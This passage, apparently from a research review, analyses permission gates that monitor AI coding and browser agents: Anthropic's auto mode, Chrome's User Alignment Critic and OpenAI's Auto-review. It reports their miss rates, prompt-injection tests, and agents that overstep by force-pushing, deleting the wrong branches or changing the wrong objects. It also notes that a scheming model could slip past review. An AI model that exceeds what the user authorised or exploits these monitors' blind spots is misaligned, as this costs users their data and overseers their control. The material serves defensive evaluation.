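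Because auto mode's classifier doesn't see what commands return, it can't catch some errors, however good its judgment. Suppose the user asks the agent to email a summary to "my boss" without giving an address. In one session, the agent takes the correct address from the user's contacts. In another, the boss has changed address, and the agent takes the old one, which now belongs to someone else, from an outdated web page. If the commands that led to each address are the same apart from their output, and the two addresses look equally plausible, the classifier can't tell the correct call from the wrong one. Fan and colleagues' proof against flat monitors has the same structure. PACT tracks the provenance that auto mode discards.

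In doubtful cases, auto mode usually blocks the call. Anthropic's example is a command that deletes a folder whose name is stored in a variable. If the variable's value isn't in the part of the conversation the classifier receives, the classifier can't determine what the command would delete, so it blocks the call. The agent can then rewrite the command with the folder's full name, which supplies the missing fact but doesn't show how the agent chose that folder.

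### Error rates in March 2026

Each call that reaches the classifier gets a quick check, in which the model answers yes or no in a single token under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the quick check flags the call, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Since only the last instruction differs, the reasoning check can reuse most of the computation from the quick one. The gate blocks a call only if both checks object:

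P(block) = P(quick check flags) × P(reasoning check agrees, given a flag)

The reasoning check can therefore release harmless calls, but also dangerous ones. Anthropic measured both effects on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, many of them disguised.

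| Checks | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check cleared about 95% of the harmless calls that the quick check had flagged, but it also released about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the quick check had caught.

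Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It deserves the most attention because the cases are real, but it is also the least certain. With 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic tuned the quick check on this same set, which may make the results look better than they are, and the set excludes any actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, a problem the next section discusses.

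At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, an agent that sends 200 harmless calls to the classifier has about a 55% chance of at least one false block, if errors are independent. Ending the session at every block would make the gate useless for long tasks, so Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent and tells it to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code escalates to the user. In March, an unattended run ended at that point. By November, Claude Code refused the action but let the unattended agent continue. This is convenient, but it gives an agent with a bad goal more chances to get past a gate that sometimes errs.

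Anthropic later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a refusal, and cited this as evidence that the gate was useful. But at the 0.4% false-positive rate above, a session with just 26 checked calls would have a 10% chance of a refusal even if the agent never tried anything dangerous. The refusals at Gusto could therefore all have been false alarms, so the figure doesn't show that the gate was useful.

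None of the March tests measured steering directly. The overeager actions involved no attacker, and the synthetic leaks tested whether the classifier could recognise a dangerous action, not whether hostile text had reached it through the agent.

### Apollo Research's attack sets

Anthropic published or commissioned all the results for auto mode here, including those from outside testers. For the August article, it worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

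On the unseen attacks, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had tuned against, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic notes that Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

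In August, Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information, whereas in March a larger input had made it worse. The difference was the source of the information. The tool results and prose in the March comparison were text that a stranger or the agent could have written. The August additions were facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work, along with explicit rules about where data may go. For instance, before a command that would discard uncommitted changes, Claude Code runs a status check itself and shows the classifier what would be lost. An attacker's persuasive web page has no effect on the result of that check.

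A gate can therefore recover some of what it loses by ignoring tool results, if trusted code looks up the facts that matter. Someone has to anticipate which facts those are, and some are missed. According to the October configuration guide, the classifier assumes that a repository is private unless its host and name suggest otherwise or the conversation shows that it is public. The agent can run a command to check, but in the requests Claude Code sends itself, the classifier receives only the command, not its output, so the user may have to say in a message whether the repository is public.

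### Trajectory Labs' injection test

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well July 2026 versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Agent model | Permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
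|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | No gate | 0.09% (average) |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |

The zero for auto mode is only weak evidence of how well the gate works. If the unguarded average covers 720 attempts on each of the three Claude models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160. The agents resisted nearly every attack on their own, so auto mode had only about two to stop. A gate that caught only half of dangerous calls would still have had a good chance of scoring zero.

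The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older agent model that wasn't part of the test, rather than against the gate. Testing whether text can steer the classifier would require cases in which an attack has already succeeded against the agent. Anthropic cautions that the results measure the underlying models more than complete products, because every agent used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

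The Codex results are more informative about gates because there were more attacks to stop. Successful attacks fell from 137 of 720 with full access to 42 with Auto-review. But full access also removes Codex's sandbox, which limits the files and networks that commands can reach, so part of the drop may come from the sandbox rather than the reviewing model. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results.

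### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar design that Google uses in its browser. A planning model reads web pages and proposes actions such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action serves the user's stated goal. If it doesn't, the Critic vetoes it and sends the planner the reason. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

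The Critic sees only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. Parker says this prevents web pages from poisoning the Critic directly, and names Willison's dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same restriction in August 2026, so it seems to have still been in place after the first months of use.

Neither article specifies what the metadata includes. A shell command contains most of the information needed to judge it, but a click is often hard to judge without information about the page. To know that a click confirms a purchase, the Critic needs something like the button's label, which the page's author writes. If the metadata omits such text, the Critic has to approve some actions without knowing what they do. If the metadata includes a filtered version, the filter becomes part of the trusted computing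 base. Parker concedes that the Critic has less context than the planner but argues that approving or rejecting one action is a simpler job. The job is simpler, but the Critic may still lack the information it needs to do it.

Chrome combines the Critic with other defenses. The full design gives the agent one set of websites it may only read and another where it may also click and type. Like the Critic, the models that choose these sites don't see web content. At launch, Google implemented a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Ordinary code also limits model-generated web addresses to known public ones, because an address can carry private data out. The agent is meant to stop and ask the user before making a purchase, sending a message or taking another consequential step.

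Google published no error rates for the Critic in either article, so there is nothing to compare with the figures for auto mode. The developers do use automated attacks to test the whole set of defences.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI made the opposite choice about context. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a gate at the edge of Codex's sandbox. The agent works freely inside the sandbox. When an action would reach outside it, such as opening a network connection, a separate Codex agent decides whether to allow it. In April 2026 this reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning level.

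According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation as of May 2026, the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the updates the main agent has shown the user, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action awaiting approval. It can also look things up with read-only checks, though it rarely does. Of the agent's own words, only its hidden reasoning is left out.

| Gate | What the model reads | What is withheld |
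|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Claude Code's own requests (November 2026) | User messages, most tool calls, CLAUDE.md, some facts that code has gathered | Tool results, the agent's prose |
| User Alignment Critic (August 2026) | The user's goal, metadata about the action | Unfiltered web content |
| Auto-review (May 2026) | User messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and outputs | The agent's hidden reasoning |

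OpenAI's reviewer can answer questions that Anthropic's classifier cannot. In the cancelled-job example, the transcript could include the output of the agent's query, so the reviewer could check whether job abc123 exists and who owns it. But the reviewer lacks the classifier's structural protection. An injected instruction in a tool's output can reach it in the attacker's words, and resistance then depends on how well the model treats that text as evidence rather than as an order.

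The sandbox reduces how often this matters. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The manual setting would have interrupted the user 720 times.

Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic or existing cases for their safety tests. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of actions that followed from prompt injection, counting only attacks that ran outside code, stole secrets or uploaded data. When they also counted destructive deletions and tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed most of the extra cases because the harm wasn't serious enough to refuse, and that their researchers often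 agreed. That may be right, but the share of missed attacks still ranges from under 1% to nearly 10% depending on which categories count.

These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because the 9.7% miss rate on synthetic overeager actions and the 17% miss rate on real ones come from different cases, collected by different companies under different definitions of overeager. Trajectory Labs' test used the same scenarios for both products, but it compared whole agents and left the Claude gate almost nothing to do. A test could measure the effect of showing tool results to a gate by giving one model the same calls with and without those results, including calls from agents that an attacker had already manipulated. Anthropic's input comparison comes closest to this, but it covered only overeager actions and its numbers are unpublished.

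Trębacz and colleagues report that attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands in both human and automated tests. OpenAI is fixing these cases but doesn't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on Auto-review to contain a model that schemes, because such a model could make a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

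### Arguments the gate has to read

A gate can't judge a call without reading it, which limits how much context can be withheld. The agent writes the arguments, possibly after reading hostile text, and in all three products a language model reads the call or some account of it. Some arguments are short, like a path or an address, and leave little room for persuasion, but others are whole scripts, commit messages or emails.

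Auto mode's policy requires some of this reading. One rule forbids the agent from putting sensitive details into messages to outsiders, and the classifier can enforce it only by reading the messages. Withholding tool results and prose stops them from steering the classifier directly, but a message body could still steer it, so protection there depends on the model behaving well.

Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that takes over the main agent might also get past the classifier. Partly for this reason, a separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like a hijacking attempt. A successful attack has to get past the detector, manipulate the agent and produce a call that the classifier classifies as both safe and in line with the user's wishes. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than beating either layer alone. It probably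 is, but multiplying the two failure rates gives the combined rate only if the layers fail independently, and an injected request that closely resembles the user's task may get past both.

Christodorescu and colleagues object that guard models in general have no formal specification and no bound on how often they fail. Withholding context from a gate addresses only part of this objection. It gives an attacker fewer places to put misleading text, but the gate's miss rate on one set of attacks still does not bound its miss rate on the next.

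The objection is strongest where a formal rule would have been enough, such as a fixed list of recipients. It is weaker for the branch example, because nobody has a formal specification of what "clean up old branches" authorises. Without a model, a gate would have to forbid the deletion, allow it or interrupt the user. Christodorescu and colleagues mention Claude Code, which combines a model's assessment with permission rules and an optional sandbox, but they still want something independent of the model to authorise protected actions.

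Whether these products meet that condition depends on how people set them up. A deny rule in Claude Code holds even if the classifier would have approved the call, as long as the rule matches the command as written. Without such a rule or a sandbox, the classifier may be the last check before a shell command runs. OpenAI says Auto-review changes the reviewer and grants no new permissions, which is accurate as far as the settings go. But actions the reviewer approves run outside the sandbox, so the model's judgment determines whether the sandbox contains the roughly 7% of actions sent for review. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

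## Judgments that rules cannot settle

Code can parse a tool call, trace its arguments and check them against a rule, but it can't work out what a user meant by a vague request. Published systems leave this and similar questions to a language model or a person. The examples below come from systems already described and from Conseca, a Google prototype that Tsai and Bagdasarian presented in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025). In Conseca, a model writes a policy for each task and ordinary code enforces it.

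| Question | Example | Who answers | What limits the damage from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the user's words authorise this action? | Does "clean up old branches" cover branches on a shared server? | Auto mode's classifier, a language model | Deny rules that code applies first |
| Is this text sensitive or harmful in context? | Does an email to Alice contain only a summary of the notes? | A language model in Sapien, which reads just the two texts | Code has already fixed the tool and the recipient |
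| May this untrusted text count as trusted? | Should the agent carry out a to-do list that arrived by email? | The user, in Prudentia | The endorsement covers only that email |
| Does the formal policy match the request? | Is a rule that allows deletions under `/tmp` what "organise my files" calls for? | The model that writes Conseca's policies, with optional review by the user | The policy lasts for one task and forbids whatever it doesn't list |

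Some of these limits are much stronger than others. A wrong endorsement in Prudentia can do more harm than a wrong answer from Sapien's model, because the wrong answer can't change the recipient. Kolluri and colleagues' Prudentia lets the agent send data to anyone if it chose the call in a trusted context, and the context stays trusted when the agent reads an email the user has endorsed. An instruction hidden in that email could make the agent send a confidential file to a stranger, and the policy would allow it. LLMbda avoids this because its endorsements can't weaken the protection of secrets.

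### What the user agreed to

Auto mode's classifier starts from the user's messages and treats anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It doesn't treat a question such as "can we fix this?" as an order. An action that serves the user's goal can therefore still be unauthorised.

The branch example comes from Anthropic's log of internal incidents. The user clearly wanted some branches deleted but hadn't said which, so the agent wrote a pattern to select the old ones. Anthropic wants the classifier to block such a command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

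Even if the classifier in the "cancel my job" case were shown where the job's identifier came from, it would still have to decide whether the closest matching name is good enough when the job might belong to a colleague.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March 2026, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, it treated the request "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. In others, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

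A request can be unclear about the action, the target or how far the effects may spread. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied these separately across 69 operations tasks, with no approval step. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it changed the wrong object or went further than the task required. Vague targets were the main cause of wrong-object errors. Agents were barely more hesitant when the wording placed the task on a shared or live system. The requests were ambiguous by design, so these figures don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, but they suggest that agents tend to guess when they could ask.

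### Limits that nobody stated

Mistakes about consent can come from poor judgment or from missing information. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). They ran the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the 128 tasks of AmPermBench. Ji, Li and colleagues built that benchmark for *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), the first independent test of auto mode. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own.

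The gates approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They also blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the authorised actions, respectively. In Codex and Qwen Code, the gate blocked authorised actions more often than out-of-scope ones, though the differences could be due to chance.

The gates scored very poorly, but for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, they were scored on a restriction that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the scope of each request, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to one component. They resubmitted the same actions to the same gates.

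| Gate | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs from the earlier figures because the gates don't always make the same decision about the same action. Across three rounds, Claude Code's gate approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

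Stronger models were no substitute for the extra sentence. Codex's gate approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's gate approved 1 of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5, down from 10, but this drop does not show better judgment. Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests that reached the reasoning check, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On 224 authorised actions from AgentDojo, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

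The study also provides evidence on whether a gate should read tool results. Across nine models tested with a common procedure, adding tool outputs didn't help when the scope was unstated, and the overall miss rate went from 58% to 62%. When the scope was stated, adding them cut the overall miss rate from 9% to 2%. The miss rate for job cancellations fell further, from 60% to 4%, because a command that cancels a job by number doesn't show who owns it. A gate judging "cancel my job" therefore needs information about both which jobs the user means to include and who owns this one. Trusted code could look up the owner. The gates received no hostile text in these tests, so the results show the benefit of reading tool outputs but not the risk.

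A gate may also detect that permission is missing and approve the action anyway. Codex's gate rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating but still approved 16 of those 76. It rated all 16 as medium risk, and its explanations for 15 of them mentioned small, limited or reversible effects. Better information about consent won't fix this error, because the gate already had that information and gave it too little weight.

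Judging permission is much easier when the evidence is explicit. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave guard models the same operation with different evidence, such as a refund under an active delegation and the same refund after someone revoked the delegation. Three security experts, working independently, agreed on 186 of 200 cases. Two of the eight guard configurations judged all 160 test cases correctly.

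One of those two, OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, did worse on requests drawn from real policy languages, wrongly denying 174 of 767 lawful requests. Using it as a second reviewer after the other perfect scorer, Qwen3.5-27B, removed Qwen's only wrong approval but blocked 171 lawful requests. A second reviewer can therefore block many lawful requests even when it is good at a closely related task.

### Sensitive to whom

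A simple rule can find a card number in an outgoing email, but it can't tell whether the recipient should have it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, from 2004, explains why. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five things that describe a flow:

- the person the information is about
- the sender
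- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is shared, such as in confidence

A flow is appropriate only if all five fit the norms of the setting. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which belongs in a message arranging a delivery but may not belong in a request for product support. The address is the same in both messages, so a gate that checks only the text can't distinguish the two uses.

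Code can supply some of the five parameters of contextual integrity. For example, auto mode's gate receives information about whether a code repository is public before the agent uploads to it, because the same upload may be routine in a private repository and a leak in a public one. Recognising what a paragraph reveals, and about whom, requires understanding the text. The transmission principle may not appear in the call. If a colleague told the user something in confidence last week, the gate has no record of it.

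*PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a form-filling assistant from 2024 that applies the theory directly. A supervising model judges each field by the sender, recipient, subject and type of information. It passes only the approved fields to the model that fills in the form, and it can refer doubtful ones to the user. That model can't reveal a field it never received, but the protection depends on the supervising model's judgment.

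Contextual integrity specifies what to ask about an information flow but doesn't supply the norms for judging it. Researchers have taken those norms from legislation or surveys. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) objects that laws don't always reflect people's actual norms, and that individual preferences may miss the collective side of privacy. People also often disagree about what counts as a violation, as *Say Something Else* (2026) points out. So even an ideal reader would find no single right answer for some messages, and someone has to choose whose norms the gate applies.

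Tsai and Bagdasarian extend the same reasoning from information to actions in general. Whether deleting an email is right depends on what it contains, whether the user wants to clear out rubbish or erase something sensitive, and whether the account is for work. No fixed rule about deletion suits all these cases, so Conseca's model writes a new one each time. Like Sapien's model, it reads the request and the tools' documentation, but it also reads any context the developer trusts, such as usernames and email addresses.

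For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model let Alice's agent send email only from her account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject, and it forbade deletions. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee's address. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. That request arguably covers the forwarding, whether or not the employee was honest.

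With Conseca, the agent completed an average of 12 of 20 tasks, compared with 14 with no policy and 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. The test used one planted email and tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. They acknowledge that a policy can be only as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences and social norms. Trusting more context would make policies more accurate but also easier to attack, since even an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction.

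### Comparing a formal policy with its source

The subject-line rule shows how a policy can differ from the user's request. The user cared about urgent emails, but the code only checks for the word "urgent" in the subject. It would block an urgent reply with the subject "Server down" and allow a trivial one with "urgent" in the subject.

Christodorescu and colleagues want systems to translate ordinary-language policies into formal ones, so that code can enforce them without a model's help. Let N be the policy in ordinary language and P the formal version. A correct translation would satisfy

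N permits a in s ⟺ P permits a in s

for every action a and every state s that the system can reach. They call this mutual entailment and argue that nobody can check it directly. Ordinary language is ambiguous, so the left side has no definite value until someone interprets N, and any automated procedure that does the interpreting will itself be right only some of the time. Undecidability can make two formal languages hard to compare, but the difficulty here arises even when P is a one-line rule.

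They divide the problem into three parts, which the instruction "do not share sensitive data" can illustrate. Grounding means connecting the instruction's words to things a computer can check. The instruction doesn't define which data are sensitive or which tool calls count as sharing, so someone has to. In a system such as NOMOS, people do part of this work in advance by writing a fixed list of conditions for the model to choose from.

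Checkability is a problem even when every term is defined, because someone must still judge whether the formula captures the sentence. Both models and people can misjudge this, as they did with the airline's cabin rule in the NOMOS study. Christodorescu and colleagues ask whether restricting the form of both the original policy and its formal version, for instance by having people write the original to a template, could make the comparison reliable enough to be useful.

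Synthesis is the task of producing P. Existing systems typically let a language model do it without validating the result. Christodorescu and colleagues want a translator that has a known bound on how far its output can diverge from the source and can update the policy as the source changes. If a user says halfway through a task that Priya may now see the sales figures, the translator should change the policy to allow that and leave the rest as it was.

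The argument is convincing for open-ended policies, but it doesn't rule out good translations of narrow ones. Jing and colleagues encoded their experts' judgments as fifty formal expressions, and two separately written programs reproduced the experts' answer in 198 of 200 cases. In the other two, the experts had accepted an approval, but the formal version had a stricter requirement for who issued it and left the case undecided. However, people had already done most of the grounding by turning the evidence into well-defined facts, and agreement on 200 listed cases can't establish agreement in every state a system might reach.

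A formal policy may still be better than asking a model about each call, even if nobody can fully verify that it was translated correctly. People can read the policy, test it on old cases and correct it before the agent starts, and text that the agent reads later can't change it. But a mistake in the policy affects every call it covers.

### How well people catch dangerous commands

A person could answer any of these questions, and the user has a great advantage over a model because the user knows what they meant. But Christodorescu and colleagues count people among a system's weak points, since users may approve prompts they don't understand and administrators may write overly permissive policies. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people review commands.

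A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or rejected its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not that the study was about approvals. Anthropic also gave auto mode the same commands. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

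| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Adding the testers as a second check behind auto mode would have caught only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were more likely to miss a command if auto mode had missed it too.

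Anthropic had an interest in this result. It published the study in the article that announced auto mode would become the default and promoted the longer unattended runs auto mode allows. Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of the article's prompt-injection results, and the tester study needs it just as much.

The design probably also made people look worse than they are on their own projects. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that commands in a test environment could do no real harm. Even if people were three times as vigilant at work, they would catch about 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate.

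The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either reviewer rejected harmless ones. Someone who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%. It also doesn't test judgments about consent, which matter more here. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's typical mistake is to recognise a danger and wrongly conclude that the user agreed to it. Real users have private intentions that could settle such a case, but the testers had none. The study is good evidence that people who face a long series of prompts stop reading them, but it can't show which reviewer is better at deciding what a request like "clean up old branches" covers.

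Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. In its March article, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

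### Fewer, larger questions

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Many also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every subscription plan, so fewer people now see the prompts.

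The two rates can't establish that people review plans well and commands badly. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, so a 97% approval rate could reflect excellent judgment or none. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. The 39% does show that users often disagree with a plan and are willing to say so. To learn whether they notice danger in a plan, somebody would have to repeat the tester study with a harmful step hidden in one.

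There is still a reasonable case for asking fewer questions, because the testers' decline suggests that each additional prompt makes the later ones less useful. If a to-do list hides a harmful item, Prudentia's single endorsement is safer than ten separate approvals only if people are more likely to notice the item in the list than the harmful call among the prompts. After 50 prompts, the chance of noticing the call was about 5%, so the list wouldn't need a high detection rate to be safer. But Kolluri and colleagues didn't test what users would notice.

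The best evidence for larger questions comes from Yang and colleagues' experiment, which reran all 128 tasks on the three agents with a sentence at the start stating the scope. None of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. Stating the scope at the start helped more than a stronger gate did later, partly because the agents read the sentence too. But the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the limits or answer a question about them, and the study didn't measure how often an agent would need to ask or how good the answers would be.

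Software could detect some ambiguous requests before the agent starts. If a user asks an agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains emails from two Bobs, Sapien currently allows a reply to either, though one of them may be an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a later version could detect that a request is underspecified and ask the user to clarify before it writes the policy. The user would only have to answer one easy question.

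But a larger question gives the agent more room to influence the answer. The agent writes the plan in prose, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. If the agent has already read a hostile web page, the plan may describe a harmful step in reassuring terms, and the user is less likely to spot it than if they saw the bare command. It is safer to ask before the agent reads anything untrusted. The user's answer can then set limits that the gate enforces on each call, whatever the agent later reads or writes.
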